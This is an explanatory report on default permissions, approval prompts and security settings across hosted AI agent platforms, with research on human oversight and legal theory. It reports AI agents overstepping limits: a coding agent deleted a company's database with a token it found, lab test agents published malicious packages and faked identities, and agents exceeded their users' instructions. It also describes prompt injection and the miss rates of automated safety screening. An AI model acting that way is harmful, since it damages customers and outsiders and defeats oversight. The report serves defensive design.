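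New Enterprise and education workspaces start with some apps already on, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Apps that OpenAI adds later are generally off until an administrator reviews them. For many apps, the administrator can also choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read, or none. This setting addresses the problem that Anthropic gives as the reason for its MCP default, and it doesn't require a prompt for every familiar call. However, administrators can't rely on it for approvals, because the builder of each workspace agent decides when that agent asks for approval.

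GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code in a customer's repository and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review. By default, GitHub limits the agent's internet access with a firewall and supplies a recommended list of permitted hosts. GitHub says that unexpected behaviour or malicious instructions could otherwise leak code and other sensitive information. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to the pull request (GitHub, *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025), so the developer sees the restriction next to the work it affected. The customer can add the missing host or turn off the firewall in the repository's settings.

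Until April 2026, customers could configure the firewall only repository by repository. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) then announced controls that let an organisation's administrator keep the firewall on everywhere and stop individual repositories from adding hosts. GitHub left these controls unset at first to preserve existing behaviour, so each repository's own settings still apply unless the organisation's administrator steps in. A customer that changes nothing therefore gets a strict default that a single repository administrator can remove.

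Microsoft's cloud offers an example of the stricter arrangement. On Azure, where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, a customer tried to give the shell tool network access and got an error saying that organisation policy disabled it for containers. The customer posted the message on a Microsoft help forum (2026), where, according to an automated answer, no setting in the request could override the policy. This error shows that one developer ran into a limit on network access, but it can't establish what every Azure customer starts with. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, developers are responsible for handling approvals. A function can require approval, and the customer's application must then check for pending requests after every run.

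Notion, which makes software for shared documents, adopted a restrictive default after trying a looser one. Keenan and Brackett's *How we built security into Custom Agents* describes a trial in which Notion's staff built more than 3,000 agents and outside customers built more than 25,000. Early versions used inside the company encouraged people to grant more access than they understood. Some gave their agents broad permission to write in Slack, the workplace chat service, and several times an agent posted to the company-wide channel. Custom Agents now start without access to most resources, and users add individual pages as needed.

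Notion also created a permission that lets an agent reply only in the Slack thread that triggered it. This was probably as important as the closed default, because a restrictive default works better when the next permission up adds only a little access. If the only permission on offer covers all of Slack, a person who wants an agent to answer one thread will grant it.

### The AgentCore starter toolkit

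The starter toolkit's launch command automatically created the role described earlier, which determines what the agent may do in the customer's AWS account. It also created a place for the agent to run, a store for its memory and a repository for its packaged program.

On 17 November 2025, Unit 42 reported to AWS that the role gave an agent access to far more than its own resources. An agent with the role could call any other agent in the account and read or corrupt its memory. It could also download any packaged program stored in the account, including software unrelated to agents, and start any of the account's code interpreters, the services in which agents run code. Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with modest permissions could act through an interpreter with broader permissions.

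Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode". The name slightly overstates the problem, because the role's broad permissions covered AgentCore and stored programs rather than the whole account, and an attacker would first have to take over one of the agents. But a company may well run an agent that reads messages from the public in the same account as one that handles its finances. At the lamp shop, an attacker who took over the support agent could have read the finance agent's memory.

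AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December, and sent its clarifications on 28 January 2026. It warned customers not to use the roles in production and agreed, in its statement to Unit 42, that they don't follow least privilege. Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles themselves.

By June 2026, AWS had published a narrower policy for the toolkit's role. The policy in a 19 June copy of the toolkit's guide gave no access to other agents, their memory or the code interpreters, but it still gave access to every repository. AWS still presented automatic role creation as a benefit, under the words "Instant Setup". AWS may have narrowed the roles that the toolkit generates to match, but the guide doesn't confirm this, and the summary of what a generated role contains is incomplete, ending in "etc."

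AWS's main permissions guide, in a copy from 3 December 2026, covers the AgentCore CLI, the toolkit's recommended replacement, and no longer mentions the toolkit. Its warning concerns the permissions of whoever deploys an agent, not what the agent can do once it is running. AWS's sample role for a running agent still allows downloads from every repository in the account. It also lets the agent obtain an access token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, with no check that the user has signed in. Elsewhere in the guide, AWS advises customers to deny that permission in production whenever their application has signed identity tokens.

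### The defaults side by side

| Setting | Open or automatic by default | Closed, limited or waiting by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Claude Managed Agents: all eight built-in tools. OpenAI Agents API: every function of a connected server | Notion Custom Agents: no access to most resources. ChatGPT workspace agents: off for Enterprise at launch | The developer or builder; for ChatGPT, an administrator |
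| Approval | Claude Managed Agents: built-in tools. OpenAI Agents API: connected servers, with no approval setting documented | Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI Responses API: connected servers. ChatGPT workspace agents: actions that write | The developer or builder |
| Outbound network | Claude Managed Agents through the API. OpenAI Agents API | Claude Managed Agents through Claude Studio. OpenAI hosted shell. Copilot cloud agent: a recommended list | Usually the developer; for the hosted shell, an administrator first; for Copilot, each repository unless the organisation takes over |
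| Credential scope | AgentCore starter toolkit, as reported in 2025: every agent and stored program in the account | Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI Agents API: vault secrets stay out of the sandbox, but a token keeps the scope the customer gave it | The customer, when it issues the token or writes the role |

Several providers are warier of other companies' servers than of code that runs in their own sandboxes. This makes sense if the danger is that an outside server receives private data or changes its functions, but less sense if the sandbox has an open network, because the shell can then reach the same servers without the checks that a connected server gets. Claude Managed Agents has this mismatch by default when a developer uses the API. The OpenAI Agents API avoids it only because its connected servers and its sandbox's network are both open by default.

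Products that an administrator manages also tend to have stricter defaults than developer interfaces, even within one company. Providers may assume that a developer who writes code against an API will read about the network setting and choose it deliberately. But some developer products start with the network closed, including OpenAI's hosted shell and the shell containers of OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one interface.

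Most of the strict settings are only defaults, and the people building agents can turn them off. A developer who benefits from the approval prompts on Claude Managed Agents can remove them with one word in a configuration file, and the builder of a workspace agent can do so in a menu. OpenAI's hosted shell is the clearest exception, because the developer can't open the network until an administrator acts. Providers can also change the defaults. OpenRouter warns that its defaults and limits may change while the product is in testing, and Anthropic reserves the right to change the list of package sites that its exception opens. A customer who wants a setting to stay the same should therefore set it explicitly, even if it matches the current default.

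### Publishing the default status

The defaults of Claude Managed Agents are spread across at least four documents. Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, lists the defaults of its agent platform in one table. For each of ten controls, the table shows what the platform provides, its default status, and what the customer still has to do. Eight of the ten are always on. For example, the agent can't use any tool until the developer defines it, and the platform cuts off tool results longer than about 50,000 characters to limit leaks.

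A customer could easily miss the remaining two defaults. The platform masks personal data in the model's output by default, but masks it in the input only if the developer opts in. Filters for harmful content are off until the customer turns them on. Guidewire tells customers to turn them on and adjust the settings, because insurance claims often contain sensitive detail that generic settings don't suit. An insurer that kept the defaults could learn from the table in a few minutes that claimants' personal details would reach the model.

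The status column lists controls of very different strength as "always on", so a reader who relied on it alone would be too confident. Software enforces the limit on tool results, so the model can't exceed it. Instruction isolation is a security prompt telling the model to treat whatever it reads as content rather than as commands, and a prompt injection may defeat it. The gateway monitors for attacks but only raises a signal for somebody to review. Guidewire acknowledges this in the column of customer duties, where it describes the customer's own input filtering as the active defence.

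Cloudera provides a similar list for Agent Studio, which customers run on their own premises. The list has seven controls that are on by default, including one that Cloudera describes as deny-by-default. That control determines which people can use which parts of the product, but it doesn't apply to the agents' outside connections. Agent Studio has no list of approved MCP servers, and any server that a project contributor adds can connect to the internet. Contributors can also read every secret stored in the project's settings. A buyer who saw only the words "deny by default" would probably expect both kinds of access to be blocked unless someone allowed them.

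Cloudera lists these gaps next to the controls and tells customers how to compensate, for example by sending the agents' traffic through a proxy that permits only approved sites. This makes its list more useful than a longer list of strengths. A table combining the two approaches would give each setting's default value, what enforces it, who can change it and what it doesn't cover.

It would also need dates. Anthropic's sample environment changed between June and November, and a developer who copied the earlier one still has an open network. An AWS role stays in a customer's account until somebody edits or deletes it. A company that ran the starter toolkit in 2025 can't tell from AWS's current guides whether its agents still have the broad role that Unit 42 reported. It has to read the role's policy to find out.

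## How developers respond to defaults and approval prompts

People who argue for strict defaults tend to assume that customers keep the settings they start with and that approval prompts protect them. AWS's broad toolkit role would matter less if most customers replaced it, and a clerk's approval would make broad access safer if the clerk read every request. The evidence that people keep defaults comes mainly from savers and consumers. Researchers have now tested people who supervise agents, and many of them approve requests they should refuse.

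### Who keeps a default

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns pensions. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees who had to sign up for a retirement savings plan with employees whose company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Automatic enrolment made people 50% more likely to take part, according to the summary in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

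Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. When the choice was yes or no, about 27 more people in every hundred ended up with the option if it was the default. But the effect varied widely. Uptake clearly rose in 46 comparisons, showed no clear change in 10, and fell in 2.

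The size of a default's effect depends partly on why people stay with it. They may stay because leaving takes effort, because they see the default as the status quo, or because they take it as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when a default worked through advice or the status quo. Developers could easily take a provider's default as advice. For example, a role that AWS's setup command creates looks like AWS's recommendation, even though AWS warns against using it in production.

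Default effects can also fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine American workplace pension plans and found that people often changed jobs, withdrew their savings, or opted out of automatic increases. The researchers estimate that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults helped most when people had to decide quickly, and made little or no difference when they had longer. A developer who has to get the support desk working by Friday is therefore more likely to keep the defaults than a bank's security team that spends a month on its review.

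### From savers to developers

The average of 27 points can't predict what developers will do. A saver may not notice a poor default for decades, whereas a developer testing an agent notices a strict default within minutes. For the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave, the developer may never notice a loose one. Developers therefore have more reason than savers to change a strict default, and perhaps less reason to change a loose one. A developer's choice also affects more people than a saver's, because it applies to every clerk who uses the agent and every shopper whose messages it reads.

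Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Only 27% usually kept the tool's default model, and 73% said they matched the model to task difficulty. These developers change a setting when they can see the benefit, but only 53% said they restricted the agent's access. Some of the others may have used tools that were already restricted, but many probably ran agents with the tool's default access. Half the sample used agents every day, so developers in general may pay even less attention to these settings.

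Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides the most detailed record of how developers respond to a strict default. It usually runs on the developer's own computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, in effect allows everything, because a Python program can do whatever a shell command can. 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

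A large share of these users did not keep the strict default, probably because it interrupted them so often. A pension default takes a little from each pay packet without requiring any action, whereas Claude Code's default could stop a developer dozens of times a day, and each prompt was a reminder that the setting could be changed. An open network produces no such reminders. Customers therefore probably keep loose defaults for longer than strict ones, and the strict defaults they do keep are probably those that rarely interrupt them, such as a closed network for an agent that never needs the internet.

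### What people catch

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the approval rate was 97%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred a different approach rather than because they saw a danger, but they were at least reading the plans.

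Measuring attention directly requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

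Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. Some of the decline may also arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

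People did better in an experiment with a task closer to the clerk's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or denied each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and still allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

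The setting made this easier. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including any recipient or amount, and more than a third of the actions went too far. The participants spent about two and a half minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to get tired. Not every approval was a mistake. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 12 let it read their bank transactions. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it.

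A second group saw only the requests that an AI model had not approved automatically. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the group, who approved them 46% of the time. Automatic screening that refers doubtful cases to a person is therefore limited by that person's judgement.

A third group could write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and overall this group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Still, when people could settle a permission in advance, they mostly put the decision off.

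Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets and least careful about access to the internet, external services and connected tools. For that access, 36% often approved without close review, although private data would leave through these channels.

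Knowing about security or privacy problems doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of such a problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. This is only a correlation, and knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, but the finding gives little reason to hope that a warning in the documentation would make people read prompts.

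In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so careful reading may well be rarer than these figures suggest. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that they save their attention for the requests that seem to matter.

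### How a prompt stops working

Habituation is the gradual loss of response to a signal that recurs without consequence. The lamp shop's clerk shows how it develops. If every call needed approval, the clerk would face 200 prompts a day. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, or one every five working days, and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. The clerk would then spend 33 minutes a day reading requests, or almost three hours for each harmful one.

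A developer may start out reading every approval prompt carefully. If every request is fine, the developer learns that careful reading never changes the answer from "allow".

Next, the clerk starts to recognise requests by a familiar part, such as the tool name, and stops reading the rest. Many developers already do this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they checked which file a request named, and 25.2% concentrated on the command or title. Someone who reads this way will usually miss a harmful request because it uses the same tool as the harmless ones. A wrongful refund, for example, differs from a proper one only in the order number or the amount.

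After that, the clerk clicks before taking in the prompt. An agent that makes five calls per ticket reaches 50 prompts on the tenth ticket, so this could happen early in the day if clerks tire as quickly as Anthropic's testers.

Finally, the clerk or the developer turns off the prompt by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a broad rule. Both harmless and harmful requests then go through without approval, including kinds of request that nobody has seen yet.

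If a reviewer catches only 5% of the harmful actions that the agent is permitted to take, 19 out of 20 still go through, compared with all of them if there were no prompts, and the shop has also paid for the clerk's time. A default that requires approval for everything can be more permissive in practice than one that requires it for a few things. If the lamp shop's agent asked for approval only for refunds above $100, the clerk might see three prompts a day and have no reason to remove them. If it asked for every ticket it read, somebody might switch off all the prompts, including the ones for large refunds. No experiment has compared the two, but there are signs that this happens. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted automatic screening because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

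Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. People rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so these figures can't be used to measure how risky automatic approval is. The reports do show that some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

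Habituation is harder to observe over months, because trust may grow for good reasons. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code for public projects on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over the same reviews, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

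But the agents improved during those seven months, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best but acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence on this point, because the planted commands were dangerous no matter how good the agent was.

### Watching instead of approving

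Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

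The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt it. Experienced users seem to watch the agent's work generally and step in occasionally instead of making many small decisions. Anthropic defended this style of oversight in a March 2026 filing to NIST, the US standards agency. It argued that if people had to approve every action, they would lose much of the benefit of an agent and might as well do the task themselves.

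Growing trust may not explain all of the change. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions are probably also more comfortable with agents than people who quit after ten. The figures therefore don't establish that experience makes any particular person approve more.

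Watching works well when a coding agent spends ten minutes on a wrong approach. Most of the interventions developers describe are of this kind. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching works much less well for a refund, which is complete a second after the agent requests it, or for an agent that works overnight.

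### Fewer prompts

Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only before reaching outside it can reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The same reduction at the lamp shop would take the clerk from 200 prompts a day to 32.

Sandboxing would probably reduce prompts less for a support agent, because a coding agent works mostly on files that a sandbox can contain, while a support agent works mostly in a ticket system outside it. The figure also measures how many prompts people had to review, not how often something went wrong. The benefit depends on the sandbox having the right limits. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since each new capability needs configuration and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

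Agent actions can also be screened automatically, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The screening model doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. A quick filter checks each action that isn't on a list of safe ones, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. Anthropic published error rates for this screening in March 2026.

| What Anthropic tested | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
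|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, among 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed almost all the needless blocks, but it also let through more dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff so that people could leave the agent to work. With 0.4% of harmless calls blocked, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would be blocked needlessly less than once a day, and it can usually find another way to proceed.

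The screening's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so by a standard statistical calculation the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The screening could misread the lamp shop's instruction to "sort out" forty complaints, just as the agent did.

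*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used requests that were deliberately ambiguous about how far the agent should go and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure. A major cause was that auto mode doesn't screen changes to files inside the user's project. Anthropic exempts these changes because developers can review and reverse them with version control, which records each edit. The exemption is reasonable for source code, but an edit to a configuration file can also change what a live system does.

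Even so, the screening did far better than people when both faced the same commands. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. Human reviewers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Asking a tired person to approve whatever the screening allows would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have brought back every prompt.

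Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When the firm Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the screening had few attacks left to stop.

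Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it also acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action before approving it. The tester study suggests that few people do this, at least after the fiftieth prompt.

### A missing experiment

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on 14 August 2026, starting with individual and small-team plans. Customers who had deliberately set another mode kept it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made auto mode the built-in starting mode on every plan. Because some customers got the new default before others, Anthropic could compare the two groups and count how many people switched back. Its published comparison, which found that business users of auto mode submit about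 25% more pull requests, is less useful for judging the effect of the default because those users had chosen auto mode, and keen users might have submitted more anyway.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned different permission defaults to customers of a hosted agent platform. The experiment would be simple. A provider whose sandboxes start with open internet access could give half of its new tenants a closed network instead and compare the two groups after three months. The other half would get the current default, so nobody would face a greater security risk than before. The provider already records settings, blocked requests and failed sessions.

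The comparison would show how many tenants keep each default, how much work a closed network prevents, and what developers do when it blocks a request they need. Some would add only the missing host, as the loosening model assumes, and others would allow access to the whole internet to get the agent working again. Nobody has published the proportions, so it isn't known how many tenants who start with a closed network would still have one at the end of the first week.

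## Who can prevent harm at lower cost

A provider has to choose a default for every setting, even though nobody knows how many tenants would keep it. One way to choose is to give the job of preventing the harm to whoever could do it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who called this party the "cheapest cost avoider", developed the approach for accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law on compensating people for harm.

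The main argument for restrictive defaults is that providers can prevent harm from agents at lower cost than developers can. A provider can narrow a setting once for every tenant, whereas each developer has to find and change it separately. A permissive default exposes all the tenants who keep it to the same failure. Some of the harm falls on people who had no say in the settings, and competition rewards providers for making setup easy. Providers should therefore ship restrictive settings and let developers who need more access turn it on. Each step of this argument faces a serious objection.

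### Judging a risk and acting on it

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, seek to minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. An accident isn't worth preventing if prevention would cost more than the harm. In their example, one neighbour likes noise and the other likes silence. If bargaining were free and both knew everything relevant, they would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law initially favoured. Defaults would matter just as little if developers knew every risk and could read every setting instantly, but finding, understanding and changing a setting takes work.

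Because bargaining also takes work, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of an accident on whoever can "most cheaply avoid" it. If it isn't clear who that is, they would put the cost on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. On a hosted service, the provider is usually best placed to do that. It has a contract with every tenant and designs the setup process, so it can make developers choose a network mode before the first session. A customer such as a lamp shop has no similar way to make the provider redesign a role.

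Courts have traditionally judged negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, propose that the court ask instead which side was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. They think this question is usually easier, since the court doesn't have to estimate the costs itself. But they acknowledge that the side best able to judge a risk isn't always the side best able to act on it, and that the court must then decide which ability matters more. This problem often arises with hosted agents. The lamp shop's developer knows what the tickets contain and which refunds are normal, while the provider controls the sandbox and the setup script.

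Calabresi was mainly concerned with who should pay after an accident. Choosing default permissions means deciding who should take precautions before one happens. A provider might be the right party to take them even if it would not owe anyone compensation.

### Fixing a setting once

The provider's main advantage is that it can spread the cost of a precaution over many customers. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider spends $50,000 designing and testing a narrower default role, and that a developer would spend $500 working out the same restrictions alone. With 1,000 tenants, the provider's version costs $50 per tenant, a tenth of what the developer would spend.

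An accident in April 2026 shows how widely one provider's fix can apply. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 as its coding agent. With a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's live database and the attached backups, the agent deleted them all. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent had used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane complained that Railway never warned the company that the token could also delete databases.

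Railway had decided what a token could do and whether a deletion was final, although it didn't host the agent. It has since recovered the data and made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Railway's own account. Deletions through Railway's dashboard already worked that way, but the agent's deletion did not. The change protects all of Railway's customers, including those who never heard about PocketOS.

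The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the case, criticizes both companies. Railway offered only a few broad kinds of token, so even a careful team couldn't create one that could only manage domains. But PocketOS should have kept such a powerful token away from the agent, and only PocketOS knew where it was. Railway could have protected all its customers by offering narrower tokens or making deletions reversible, whereas better token storage at PocketOS would have protected only PocketOS.

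The objection to leaving precautions to the provider is that it knows little about each tenant. In its filing to NIST, Anthropic imagines a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user wanted to delete only that person's emails from last month. Nothing has malfunctioned, and whether the agent's reading was helpful or harmful depends on context it may not have. The provider doesn't have that context either. It can't tell from a configuration that the lamp shop can easily afford a wrong $40 refund, or that a leak would ruin a clinic using the same settings.

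Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a similar problem with unusual losses. A violinist who takes a job in a foundry knows better than the employer how much they would lose from a crushed hand, so it makes sense for workers' compensation to cover only what an ordinary worker would lose. A provider can likewise set its defaults for an ordinary tenant and expect the clinic to tighten them. This works only if the clinic knows it is unusual and can find the settings.

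A warning doesn't necessarily make the customer a better judge than the operator of how to avoid harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff consider a product that very occasionally causes a user to lose a leg. A warning does little for users unless they know whether they are at special risk and have something else to use, whereas the manufacturer can look for a safer product. Similarly, a warning not to use a broad role in production does little for a developer who has no narrower role ready to replace it.

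Even when a customer is careless, the provider may be better placed to prevent the accident. An employer who knows that workers sometimes misuse a machine can buy one that is harder to misuse. Providers are in a similar position because they can see from their own records how readily people approve an agent's requests.

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that when either side could prevent a harm and neither knows who could do so at lower cost, both may do too little. Each side's care makes an accident less likely, which also protects the other side from liability, so both are tempted to rely on each other. PocketOS and Railway may have relied on each other in a similar way, with PocketOS assuming that its token was limited and Railway assuming that its customers would guard their tokens.

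Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa would prefer rules set in advance, with fines for anyone who breaks them even if no accident follows, though they assume an ideal regulator. A clearly stated default partly does this by telling developers beforehand which precautions the provider has taken and which are left to them. But it carries no fine, so it gives neither the provider nor developers a new reason to be careful. Their analysis also covers cases where one side's care makes the other's unnecessary, but with agents, precautions by both sides often help. For example, a narrow token limits the damage when the sandbox's network is more open than it should be.

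### Failures that happen together

Suppose 420 tenants keep open network access that they don't need, and each has a 1% chance per year of a leak that costs $200,000. If the leaks are unrelated, about four tenants have a leak each year. But these tenants may all run the same model with the same settings, so an attack that works on one could work on the rest. In the extreme case, all 420 tenants have a leak in the same year, once every 100 years on average, at a total cost of $84 million.

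The average loss is $840,000 a year in both cases, but the second is much harder to deal with. A provider's security team can help four customers over a year, but it probably can't help 420 in a week. An insurer that could easily pay for four leaks might be unable to pay for 420 at once.

A restrictive default can also break many customers' agents at the same time. If a provider blocked bulk exports overnight, every shop that relied on them would have a broken agent the next morning. Providers therefore have a good reason to tighten defaults for new tenants first, since new tenants don't yet depend on the old defaults. GitHub avoided this kind of disruption by leaving its new firewall controls unset.

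If a restriction breaks agents, the provider can restore the old setting that afternoon, but nobody can recall a leaked ticket archive. Restricting too much is therefore usually the safer mistake, though this depends on the agent's job. The lamp shop's exports can wait a day, but blocking an agent that reorders medicines for a hospital might do more harm than the restriction was meant to prevent.

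Relying on the provider also means that many tenants depend on the same safeguard. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) describes a flaw in an AWS service that let administrators block their staff from using AI chat agents. AWS's servers did not fully check the restriction, so staff could still reach the blocked agents. The security firm Fog Security reported the flaw on 4 March 2026, and AWS had fixed it in every region by 12 March. Administrators could have done little themselves, because AWS gave them no other way to block those agents.

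The flaw could undermine the restriction for every customer who used it, and AWS restored it for all of them with a single repair that took eight days. The problem stayed within each customer's own account. AWS rated its severity as "none" and didn't tell customers, a decision that Fog Security disputes. Providers that take precautions on behalf of thousands of tenants also need to test those precautions and tell tenants when one fails, because tenants may have no other way to find out.

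### People who chose nothing

When an agent leaks the lamp shop's tickets, strangers get the names and addresses of shoppers who had no control over the agent's settings. PocketOS's customers were in a similar position. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records disruption to both the company and the rental businesses that used its software.

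An agent can also harm people who have no connection with its user. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents under test at AI labs and a government institute affected outside systems. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, a Claude model published a malicious software package, and 15 computers installed it. The model had internet access, although its instructions stated otherwise. These incidents show how far harm can spread when a network that people believe to be closed is open. They can't show how often rented agents harm outsiders, because they came from tests of unusually aggressive behaviour.

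In some cases an outsider is the cheapest cost avoider. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore assign outside platforms some responsibility for prevention. At the lamp shop, the payment company might easily notice fifty refunds in an hour. But shoppers can do almost nothing to protect themselves except leave details out of their complaints.

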